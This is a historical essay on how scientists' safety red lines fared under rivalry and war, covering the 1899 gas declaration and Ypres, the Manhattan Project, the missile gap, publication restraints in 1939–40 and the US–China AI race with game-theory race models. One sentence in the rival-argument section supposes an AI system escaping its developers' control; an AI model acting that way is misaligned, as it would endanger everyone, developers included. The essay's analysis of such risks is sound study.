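# What Happened to Scientists' Safety Red Lines Under Rivalry and War: Nuclear Weapons, Biological Weapons, Cryptography and AI

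## What a red line is and what it means for one to hold

Scientists and engineers who work on dangerous technologies have often announced limits on their work, commonly called red lines. Physicists have refused to build nuclear weapons, biologists have halted experiments that might create new diseases, cryptographers have declined to give governments a way into encrypted messages, and AI companies have told armies not to use their products for certain purposes. Many of these limits later met the objection that a rival state or wartime enemy would not observe them, so keeping them was pointless or dangerous. Only some of the limits survived that objection.

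### Definition

A red line is a public statement by researchers, or by the organisation they work for, that they will not do a specified thing or will not allow it. The statement has to be public so that others can hold them to it, and specific so that others can tell when they have crossed the line.

Recent writing on AI uses the term similarly. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on AI uses and behaviours too dangerous to permit. That definition doesn't specify who issues the prohibition. This matters a good deal in the history of scientists' commitments, because whoever makes the promise must later keep it or drop it.

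A warning or an appeal can resemble a red line without being one. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a warning that urged governments to agree on such lines by the end of 2026. The statement did not set out what the lines should be, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out, and the signatories promised nothing about their own work.

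Forecasting a danger doesn't commit anyone to stopping work either. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* cites former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of a 10–20% total risk of human extinction from AI. A person can believe that and go on building AI. People can also call for a halt while thinking the risk is small. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although Berg said in 2015 that its members had privately thought the risk was probably little or none.

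General principles are harder to separate from red lines, because diplomats often write both into one document. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the delegates agreed that an army's right to choose its means of injuring the enemy “is not unlimited”, a general principle whose breach no one could date. They also drew up a promise not to fire gas shells, which is a red line because an army would breach it at an identifiable time.

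A law applies even to people who never agreed to it. It can make a red line binding on everyone, and it can exist where no scientist drew one.

### Forms and features of commitment

People have tried to make red lines binding in six main ways:

- Personal refusal: the physicist Joseph Rotblat leaving the atomic bomb project in 1944.
- Joint pledge: eighteen West German physicists renouncing nuclear weapons work in 1957.
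- Moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research: the 1974 pause in some DNA experiments.
- Law: the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.
- Technical design: a messaging service whose operator holds no key to its users' messages.
- Contract or company policy: an AI supplier's rule about what an army may do with its model.

Commitments of the same form can differ in whom they bind, whether they carry conditions, whether outsiders can see a breach, what a party loses by leaving, and who can change the terms. The International Peace Conference's 1899 *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* illustrates all five. Its parties agreed not to use “projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases”.

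*Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare* (Bunn, 1969) counts 27 governments bound by the declaration, including every participant in the conference except the United States. The American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, refused because gas shells were not yet in practical use and because he thought gas as humane as other weapons. The declaration did not bind chemists or chemical firms. A joint pledge by scientists, by contrast, binds those who sign it but leaves the state free to hire someone else.

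The promise was also conditional, unlike a pacifist's refusal to make weapons. It applied only in a war between countries that had made it, and it lapsed for that war as soon as a country that had not made it joined one side. On a plain reading, America's entry into the First World War in 1917 would have ended the promise for the rest of that war.

The declaration did not provide for verification, meaning ways for outsiders to find out whether a party is keeping its commitment. A gas attack is obvious once it happens, but preparations for one can be hidden. In early 1915, German gas troops moved up to the front posing as disinfection crews.

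Leaving was easy, because a government only had to write to the Netherlands and wait a year, and it faced no penalty. Its withdrawal freed only itself and did not change the terms for the others. Company policies are weaker in this respect, because the company that a policy restrains has usually written it and can amend it without asking anyone. Technical design is the hardest of the three to change, because an operator who never built a master key has to re-engineer the product before it can hand one over.

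### Three tests, and the gas attack at Ypres

Saying that a red line "held" can mean that its wording did not change, that conduct matched the wording, or that the feared outcome did not happen. A line can pass one of these tests and fail another. The history of the gas declaration shows how much the results can differ.

By the autumn of 1914 the armies on the Western Front had dug in, and the German high command wanted a way to break the stalemate. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, set up a committee of scientists, industrialists and officers to look into chemical weapons. A sneezing powder and then a tear gas achieved almost nothing. Fritz Haber, who directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry in Berlin and had worked out how to synthesise ammonia, then proposed chlorine, which is heavier than air and would sink into the enemy's trenches. He preferred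 to fire it in artillery shells, but the army had to save ammunition, so he settled for releasing it from steel cylinders when the wind was favourable.

Haber joined the small staff that commanded the gas troops and urged the army to fill many of their officer posts with scientists. On 22 April 1915, after the wind had spoiled seven earlier attempts, the troops opened 5,730 cylinders near Ypres in Belgium and released about 150 tons of chlorine along six kilometres of front. By one common estimate the gas killed about 1,000 soldiers and injured 5,000.

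German defenders of the attack later argued that the text did not cover it because the gas was released from cylinders, not projectiles. In the early 1920s, Haber told a committee of the German parliament that the army had either used no shells or used shells that also carried explosives, so that spreading gas was not their “sole object”. According to Bunn, the French had defended their own tear gas projectiles by maintaining that the gas was neither asphyxiating nor deleterious.

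On 18 May 1915, within a month of the attack, a member of the British Parliament asked whether any convention forbade asphyxiating gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, conceded that the terms covered only projectiles, but said the delegates had obviously meant to stop the spreading of gas by any means (Hansard, 1915).

There is little evidence that a better-drafted text would have stopped the attack. The legal historian Miloš Vec, in a chapter of *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017), reports that the German legal justifications on record all date from after the attack. Haber said in 1923 that Falkenhayn had apparently reviewed the legality of gas in person, but he said this in his own defence. The Germans chose cylinders because they needed to save shells, so the fact that cylinders were also legally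 convenient seems accidental.

The other German arguments support the same conclusion. One was that the attack was a reprisal for earlier French use of gas. But a reprisal is a response to a breach of a rule, so claiming one admits that the rule applies. A separate Hague rule banned “poison or poisoned weapons” without mentioning projectiles, and German writers responded that gas was not a poison. A government with this many defences was probably not depending on any one of them. Still, many senior German officers openly detested gas, and an outright ban might have given them a stronger basis for objecting.

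The declaration passes the first test easily. Friedrich and colleagues' volume describes it as still valid treaty law for the signatories and their successor states, and Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists it as in force since 4 September 1900 in its entry *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*. Whether it held in conduct depends on how it is read, because the use of gas cylinders complied with its wording but defeated its purpose. The outcome was what the delegates had wanted to prevent. Britain and France had gas weapons of their own within months, and by the armistice about half of the German army's shells, and a quarter of Britain's, contained chemical agents. By one count, gas killed 90,000 people in the war and injured 1.3 million.

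During the war, Haber's institute came under military command and grew to about 1,500 staff. Haber never renounced gas warfare, which he believed was humane and could shorten a war. He did more than any other chemist to defeat the declaration, but he had never made the promise in it himself.

The episode also complicates current advice on drafting red lines. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) recommends that a red line be clear, obviously justified and universal, where "clear" means that the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. The word "projectile" is fairly clear, but it specified how the gas was delivered, and people feared the gas itself.

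### Lines that survived and lines that nobody tested

A red line is tested only when someone it binds has both the means to cross it and a serious reason to do so. The declaration against gas shells appeared to succeed from 1900 until the First World War, but that record is little evidence that it could restrain anyone. Gas shells were barely past the design stage, so governments gave up nothing by forgoing them.

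In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments renounced the use in war of bacteriological weapons, gases and “all analogous liquids, materials or devices”, which closed the gap over projectiles. This ban was tested in the Second World War, when Britain considered using gas as a last resort against invasion and Germany considered using it too. Neither used it on the battlefields of Europe, so the line held. Bunn cites a study of internal British papers which found that fear of German retaliation was the main deterrent, and that the treaty reinforced a dislike of gas that many officers already felt.

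The United States is the odd case because its conduct and the outcome were both good without a binding text, the reverse of Ypres. It had signed the Geneva Protocol but had not ratified it, so no treaty barred it from using gas. President Roosevelt nonetheless declared in 1943 that the country would not use gas unless its enemies did so first. After Germany's defeat, American planners considered using gas against Japanese forces, but the joint chiefs never recommended it to the president.

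The absence of a feared outcome does not prove that a commitment prevented it. Biologists kept to the moratorium of 1974, and no engineered epidemic followed. But Berg said in 2007 that the committee had overestimated the risks, so there might have been no epidemic even without the moratorium.

### War, rivalry and competition

War puts the most pressure on a commitment, because keeping it may mean losing lives or the war itself. *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?* (2019), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, repeats the observation that American objections to unrestricted submarine warfare lasted only hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It also describes a ban that partly survived. An 1868 declaration had banned small incendiary projectiles, which proved very good at destroying observation balloons. German pilots in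 the First World War carried them with written orders to fire at balloons and never at other aircraft.

Rivalry between states can weaken a red line before any fighting starts. In 1899 governments promised, for a limited term, not to drop explosives from balloons. According to the ICRC article, France and Germany refused to renew the promise in 1907, seven years before they went to war with each other. Rival governments act on guesses about what the other side is doing, and those guesses can be badly wrong, as with the German atomic bomb that Allied physicists feared from 1939.

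For a firm, the threat is smaller and more constant: a competitor with looser rules may take its customers, staff or contracts. A government that wants the product can add to this pressure by invoking a foreign rival. The AI company Anthropic faced both kinds of pressure in its dispute with the Pentagon. In August 2026, a California judge found the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk unlawful (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later, ABC News reported that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation (*Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

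### Timeline

| Year | Field | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Biological | Geneva Protocol bans the use of bacteriological weapons in war |
| 1939 | Nuclear | Physicists campaign to keep research on nuclear fission out of print |
| 1942–45 | Nuclear | The United States builds the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project and uses it on Japan |
| 1957 | Nuclear | Eighteen West German physicists refuse to work on nuclear weapons |
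| 1972 | Biological | Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature |
| 1974–75 | Biological | Biologists pause some DNA experiments, then set safety rules at Asilomar, California |
| 1976 | Cryptography | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publish the idea of public-key encryption |
| 1993 | Cryptography | The US government proposes the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a backdoor (a deliberate way for a third party to read the data) |
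| 2016 | Cryptography | Apple resists an order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone |
| 2018 | AI | Google publishes principles that rule out AI for weapons |
| 2023 | AI | An open letter calls for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| 2025 | AI | Google drops its weapons pledge |
| 2026 | AI | Anthropic and the Pentagon meet in court |

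## The argument that a rival will do it anyway

The rival argument against a red line is that an adversary will not observe it. Physicists used this argument to justify building the atomic bomb, and American officials now use it about Chinese AI. It depends on four premises: the rival is trying to build the technology, the rival can succeed, our restraint will not slow the rival down, and coming second is worse than both sides going ahead.

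### The premises and the replies to them

Governments often don't know whether a rival is developing a weapon. Rivals hide real programmes and boast about imaginary ones, and the officials who assess the threat may work for the service that would get the money to counter it. Supporters of starting a project anyway usually argue that proof might come too late, and that if an enemy could win a war with a new weapon, even a modest chance that he is building it is worth guarding against. This is a good reason to start, but it no longer applies once the government knows whether the rival is building the weapon.

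A rival who tries may still fail for lack of materials, staff or time. But forecasters both overestimate and underestimate rivals. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield warns against wrongly believing one is in a race, but acknowledges that American analysts expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

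The side that is ahead can start or speed up a rival's programme by proving that the technology works, losing secrets to spies, or frightening the rival, so it is a mistake to assume that restraint changes nothing. Belfield attributes the Soviet Union's speed in building the bomb to espionage inside the Manhattan Project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper about artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can), argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Still, some rivals go ahead regardless. The Soviet Union enlarged its secret biological weapons programme after the United States had closed its own.

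Whether joining a race is better than letting a rival win depends on how the technology affects its owner. A country can use its own atomic bombs to deter an enemy from using theirs, so building them offers some protection. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would endanger everyone, including the developers, and a second project would add another chance of disaster without removing the first. Someone who fears the rival enough may still accept the extra risk, but that is a judgement about how bad the rival's victory would be, which technical evidence cannot settle.

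### Two payoff tables

Game theorists put the disagreement into tables in which each of two sides either restrains itself or races. Each cell gives our payoff first and the rival's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **We race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The argument describes a prisoner's dilemma. If higher numbers mean better outcomes, racing gets us 4 instead of 3 when the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 when the rival races. Racing is better either way, and the rival reasons the same way, so both sides race and get 2 when they could have had 3 by holding back. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the case for racing in this form before rejecting it.

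Even a side that was certain of the other's restraint would do better by racing, so trust doesn't help. A 2-point penalty for racing would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side did, provided that somebody could detect the racing and impose the penalty.

Now change one thing, so that racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
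| **We restrain** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **We race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each side now does best by doing whatever the other does. If the rival restrains itself with probability *p*, restraint gives us an average of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing gives us 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above one half.

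The worse it is to be left behind, the more trust restraint requires. If restraining alone is worth −2 instead of 1, *p* has to be above four fifths. A politician who persuades the public that second place would be a catastrophe can thus defeat the case for restraint without new evidence about the rival.

The two tables differ only in whether winning alone is better for a side than mutual restraint. People who expect the winner to control the future will use the first table, and those who expect the invention to harm the winner will use the second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) takes the more hopeful view that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

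*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) produces both patterns with one model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, and the chance of a disaster depends on how far their capabilities are ahead of safety. When the hazard is low, firms that start with equal safety never settle into going slowly together. When it is intermediate, racing and going slowly are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Faster progress on safety favours going slowly, but it does not remove the racing equilibrium.

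### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety *n* teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weak team can catch up by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

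A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning, as opposed to watching a rival win, is worth *se*, so the cut gains the team *εse*/*μ*. It costs *ε*/*n*, the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

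*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or total safety if that comes to more than 1.

The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. Extra teams raise it because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from winning carelessly. Enmity between teams raises it because losing is worse for them. A large *μ* lowers it because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, *Δ*, over the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety level *Δ* below the leader's, which stops being worthwhile once the leader has lowered its own level to *Δ*/*e*. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes few precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams stay fairly safe and weak ones take large risks.

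Setting *μ* = 2 in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The pattern has exceptions. When *μ* and enmity are both low, public information can be safer than private information. When teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, fits the model's prediction that weak teams take the risks.

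The finding about information does not justify secrecy in general, because the teams in this model choose once and cannot make agreements. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible. In a single race, a team that learns a rival is close is tempted to cut corners, but parties to a lasting agreement need to see each other's progress to know whether anyone is cheating. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing tends to promote secrecy, so a race may also keep the parties from seeing that progress.

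The existence of a race is an assumption of the model, so a team can't use the model to find out whether it has rivals. The atomic scientists were wrong about that for much of the war.

### The German bomb

In August 1939, Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs. His letter, which he had worked on with the physicist Leo Szilard, noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that a Berlin institute, where the son of a senior German official worked, was repeating American experiments (Einstein, 1939, *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*). Einstein did not claim that Germany was building a bomb. He asked for a go-between with the physicists, a supply of uranium ore and more money for university experiments.

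The suspicion was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and the German army took over uranium research when the war began. But by 1941 Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle, though beyond Germany's means in wartime. Gottstein, a physicist who has written on Heisenberg's wartime work, adds that Heisenberg thought it was probably beyond the means of Germany's enemies too. He therefore had little reason to fear losing the race that the Americans thought they were in.

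In June 1942 German physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources at hand. The Germans then gave up the bomb project, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* (1945). They continued small-scale research, mostly towards a reactor. The premise that Germany could succeed in time was therefore false from June 1942 at the latest, six months before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction.

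The Americans did not know this. A British spy, Paul Rosbaud, may have reported the German decision during the war, but *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* describes the published evidence as thin. In late 1943 the US Army set up the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers who followed the advancing Allied armies to find out how far Germany had got. Two Italian physicists told the team that a German bomb would take at least a decade. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie said he believed the Germans had made little progress.

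Documents found in Strasbourg in November 1944 provided the decisive evidence. Samuel Goudsmit, the Alsos Mission's chief scientist, later called them "irrefutable" proof that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. He remarked that this was eight months before the first American test (Quinn, 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*).

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted more certainty. The Germans had taken about 1,200 tons of uranium ore from Belgium in 1940, and he reasoned that they might be preparing a bomb as long as the ore was missing. He did not write that a German bomb in this war seemed definitely ruled out until American personnel found most of the ore in a salt mine in the spring of 1945. His caution is defensible, but accepting his view puts the end of the German threat only a few months later.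 The Americans tested their bomb in July and used two on Japan in August, after Germany had surrendered.

By then the Soviet Union had replaced Germany as the rival. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014) describes how the team acquired a second aim in 1945, to keep German scientists and nuclear materials away from the Soviets. In March, 612 American bombers destroyed a plant north of Berlin because it lay in the future Soviet zone and American troops could not reach it first. The war with Japan was another reason to build the bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the project when the German threat had gone, but almost everyone else stayed.

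The Allies held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house with hidden microphones, and recorded their reactions to Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that the Germans had failed because the physicists, on principle, had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, who co-discovered fission, replied that he didn't believe this but was thankful they had failed.

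The evidence is against Weizsäcker's moral explanation, which would mean that German scientists kept an unspoken red line that the Allies crossed. *Bomb Apologetics* treats that explanation as a self-serving story that the prisoners devised after the news. Heisenberg said that in 1942 the scientists would not have had the “moral courage” to ask the government for 120,000 workers. Paul Harteck, a chemist on the project, complained about staff and materials. The estimate given to Speer is enough to explain the decision.

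Belfield thinks the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) takes the same view. One reader of Belfield's essay went further, arguing that scepticism about German progress would have been the wrong response when a Nazi monopoly was possible. What happened after Strasbourg is harder to defend. The argument for starting the project depended on facts about Germany, and by the time those facts changed, the project had a large staff, a nearly finished weapon and other uses for that weapon.

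Belfield also suggests that the American effort brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That estimate is a guess, but it is plausible that the effort sped up their development, because the project cost 0.4% of American output in its peak year, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime.

### The missile gap

The United States made a different mistake in the late 1950s. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, a government advisory panel warned in the Gaither Report of a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The fear was that Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, worked seventy-hour weeks on preventing such an attack. He and a colleague didn't join the pension plan because they doubted they would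 live to collect a pension.

A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), records the agencies' forecasts from a year earlier. The CIA had expected 150 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, the Army and Navy had expected 50, and the Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large American missile force, had expected 200.

In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, as the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows. Ellsberg recalled a figure of four, against about forty American missiles. On either figure, the United States was ahead. Belfield attributes the four to an estimate from June 1961, apparently in error, because another document published by the State Department gives that estimate as 50–100.

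Unlike Germany, the Soviet Union had a working programme and could have built many more missiles than it did. The Americans overestimated how hard it was trying. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles “like sausages”. The error then persisted because the US government classified the corrected figures and the analysts who had doubted the missile gap had little influence. The Americans didn't slow their own build-up when they learned the truth.

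Two well-chosen cases can't show that mistaken races are typical. When a reader pointed this out, Belfield agreed and said he had meant the essay as a cautionary tale. Nobody in that exchange had counted how often governments imagine a race and how often they miss a real one.

### The United States and China

The Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Chinese officials describe their aims differently. That month Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI, and in August China's cabinet issued its "AI Plus" plan, which is mostly about spreading AI through industry and public services. Governments have reasons to sound peaceful, so these statements are weak evidence of China's intentions. Some Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions.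 The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has said its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence.

The evidence that China can succeed is mixed. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold. But the research group Epoch AI estimated later that year that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. Its data covered only a minority of the world's clusters. Good engineering can partly make up for a shortage of chips, so the evidence suggests that China can follow closely but would find it hard to pull ahead.

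American companies also accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected answers from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused, and Anthropic used the episode to argue for tighter controls on chip exports.

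People usually cite accusations of distillation, in which Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, as proof that China is racing. If the accusations are true, they also undermine the claim that American restraint would not slow China, because these companies would have less to copy if American models improved more slowly. The Soviet bomb program similarly drew on American work, through spies in the Manhattan Project. How much American restraint would slow China depends on how much of its progress comes from copying, which can't be determined from the accusations.

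Those who believe in the race can point to capable Chinese companies with declared ambitions, and to the military advantage a large lead might bring, without assuming that Beijing has a secret plan for AGI. The Bulletin article argues that talk of an "AI gap" resembles the earlier scares. It adds that countries can easily fake advances in AI, and that a rival may then spend heavily to match an ability that doesn't exist. *Against racing to AGI* makes the stronger claim that an American sprint would make a Chinese one more likely.

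These positions are less opposed than they look, because a government that misreads its rival can start a race that becomes real once the rival responds. In a stag hunt, both sides may prefer mutual restraint and still race because neither expects it from the other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Meanwhile, some AI companies have written the rival argument into their safety policies, in clauses that let them loosen the rules if a competitor does.

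## Agreements not to publish dangerous results

The rival argument usually counts against a red line, but it can support one that restricts only publishing. If an enemy may be working on the same weapon, scientists have good reason not to publish results that would help the enemy build it. Nuclear physicists failed to agree to withhold such results in 1939 but succeeded in 1940. A generation later, the US government tried to persuade cryptographers to do the same. In December 2026, two AI companies adopted the practice for some of their findings.

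### How a publication restraint works

The people who can obtain a dangerous result agree not to publish it. They usually continue the research and share their findings with one another, so they give up much less by staying silent than by refusing to do the work. A country that declines to build a weapon may face a rival that has it, while physicists who build it in secret lose only public credit and outside criticism. But silence does not limit what the insiders or their government do with the result. It also seldom lasts, since anyone with the right equipment can repeat the experiment.

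A single laboratory can defeat the agreement by publishing, because readers need only one paper. Suppose ten laboratories can make a measurement and each has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With twenty laboratories, it is about 36%. Real laboratories also watch each other, and one that expects a leak has a reason to publish first and take the credit, as in the stag hunt but with more players.

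### Szilard's campaign of 1939

In 1935, when there was still little to keep secret, Leo Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. According to the historian Weart in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists found the idea alien to science. They also thought the chain reaction Szilard described was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

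News of fission reached New York in January 1939. If a splitting uranium nucleus released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University, to keep research on this possibility secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and saw no reason to alarm anyone.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled saying that he personally felt nothing should be published if uranium emitted neutrons. In the letter itself, he wrote only that some physicists in New York were discussing whether to hold back results and had reached no conclusion, and he promised a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy.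 No cable came for weeks, and the French assumed the Americans had dropped the idea. “We simply published,” one of them said later. Their note in *Nature* in mid-March showed that fission releases neutrons.

Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing at Columbia. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later, Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi on whether to delay publication. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to abide by the majority, and he asked the journal to hold the papers. When the French note appeared, he argued that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the key figure, the number of neutrons each fission releases.

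On 31 March Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed proposal from the group. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them back. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and Niels Bohr went along although he doubted the plan would work.

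Joliot-Curie's team answered that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported on the Washington group's neutrons. Szilard explained that those neutrons were of a different, harmless kind. On 7 April Joliot-Curie cabled that he favoured publishing, and the same day his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but a chain reaction is plausible at either value.

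Joliot gave Szilard his reasons on 19 April. He wrote that he agreed with the principle of a pact, but that it had to cover every laboratory able to work on the question to be effective. He added that newspapers had already explained what fission might lead to. His colleagues later recalled that they had also feared losing priority, and with it the money to develop nuclear power, and had doubted that two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group could speak for American physics.

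OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, blames the pact's collapse largely on Joliot-Curie's refusal. He was the only person Szilard's circle approached abroad who refused, but American support was also uncertain. Fermi had agreed against his own judgement, and George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had to decide, was still deliberating when the French cable arrived. Joliot-Curie's objection was also sound, because the proposed pact left out German and Soviet physicists, who could have done the experiment themselves.

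The French estimate appeared on 22 April. It prompted George Thomson to warn the British government, Georg Joos to write to the German education ministry, and two Hamburg physicists to write to the German army. Complete silence would probably have delayed these approaches by months at most, though those were the last months before the war.

### From Breit's committee to state secrecy

In July 1939 Szilard told Joliot-Curie that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still form a “second line of defense”. When war began in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing.

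Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to act. He suggested paying young physicists extra if they held back papers, since they had not yet built reputations. In April 1940 an admiral sitting in on the committee replied that the scientists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary. So Szilard worked through his acquaintances. He withheld his own calculations for a reactor and persuaded one of Fermi's students to hold back a finished thesis. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would turn into a new fissionable element, now called plutonium, inside a reactor. Turner agreed to delay publication.

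On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, reported the first step of the process Turner had described. They were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not noticed the connection with fission. Nobody had broken a promise, but a restraint that depends on personal persuasion doesn't reach people who don't know that their result is dangerous.

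Protests from physicists as far away as Britain strengthened a plan that Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just started. Breit sat on a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His reviewers approved the harmless papers for publication and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

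Within weeks Breit's committee controlled everything Americans published on fission. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but the country was now “essentially on a war basis”. France was falling as the letters went out. Breit also had advantages that Szilard had lacked. He needed the cooperation of only a few editors in one country, an academy backed him, and his scheme protected authors' claims to priority. The French, British and Germans had already gone quiet, so Americans who stayed silent no longer risked losing credit to them.

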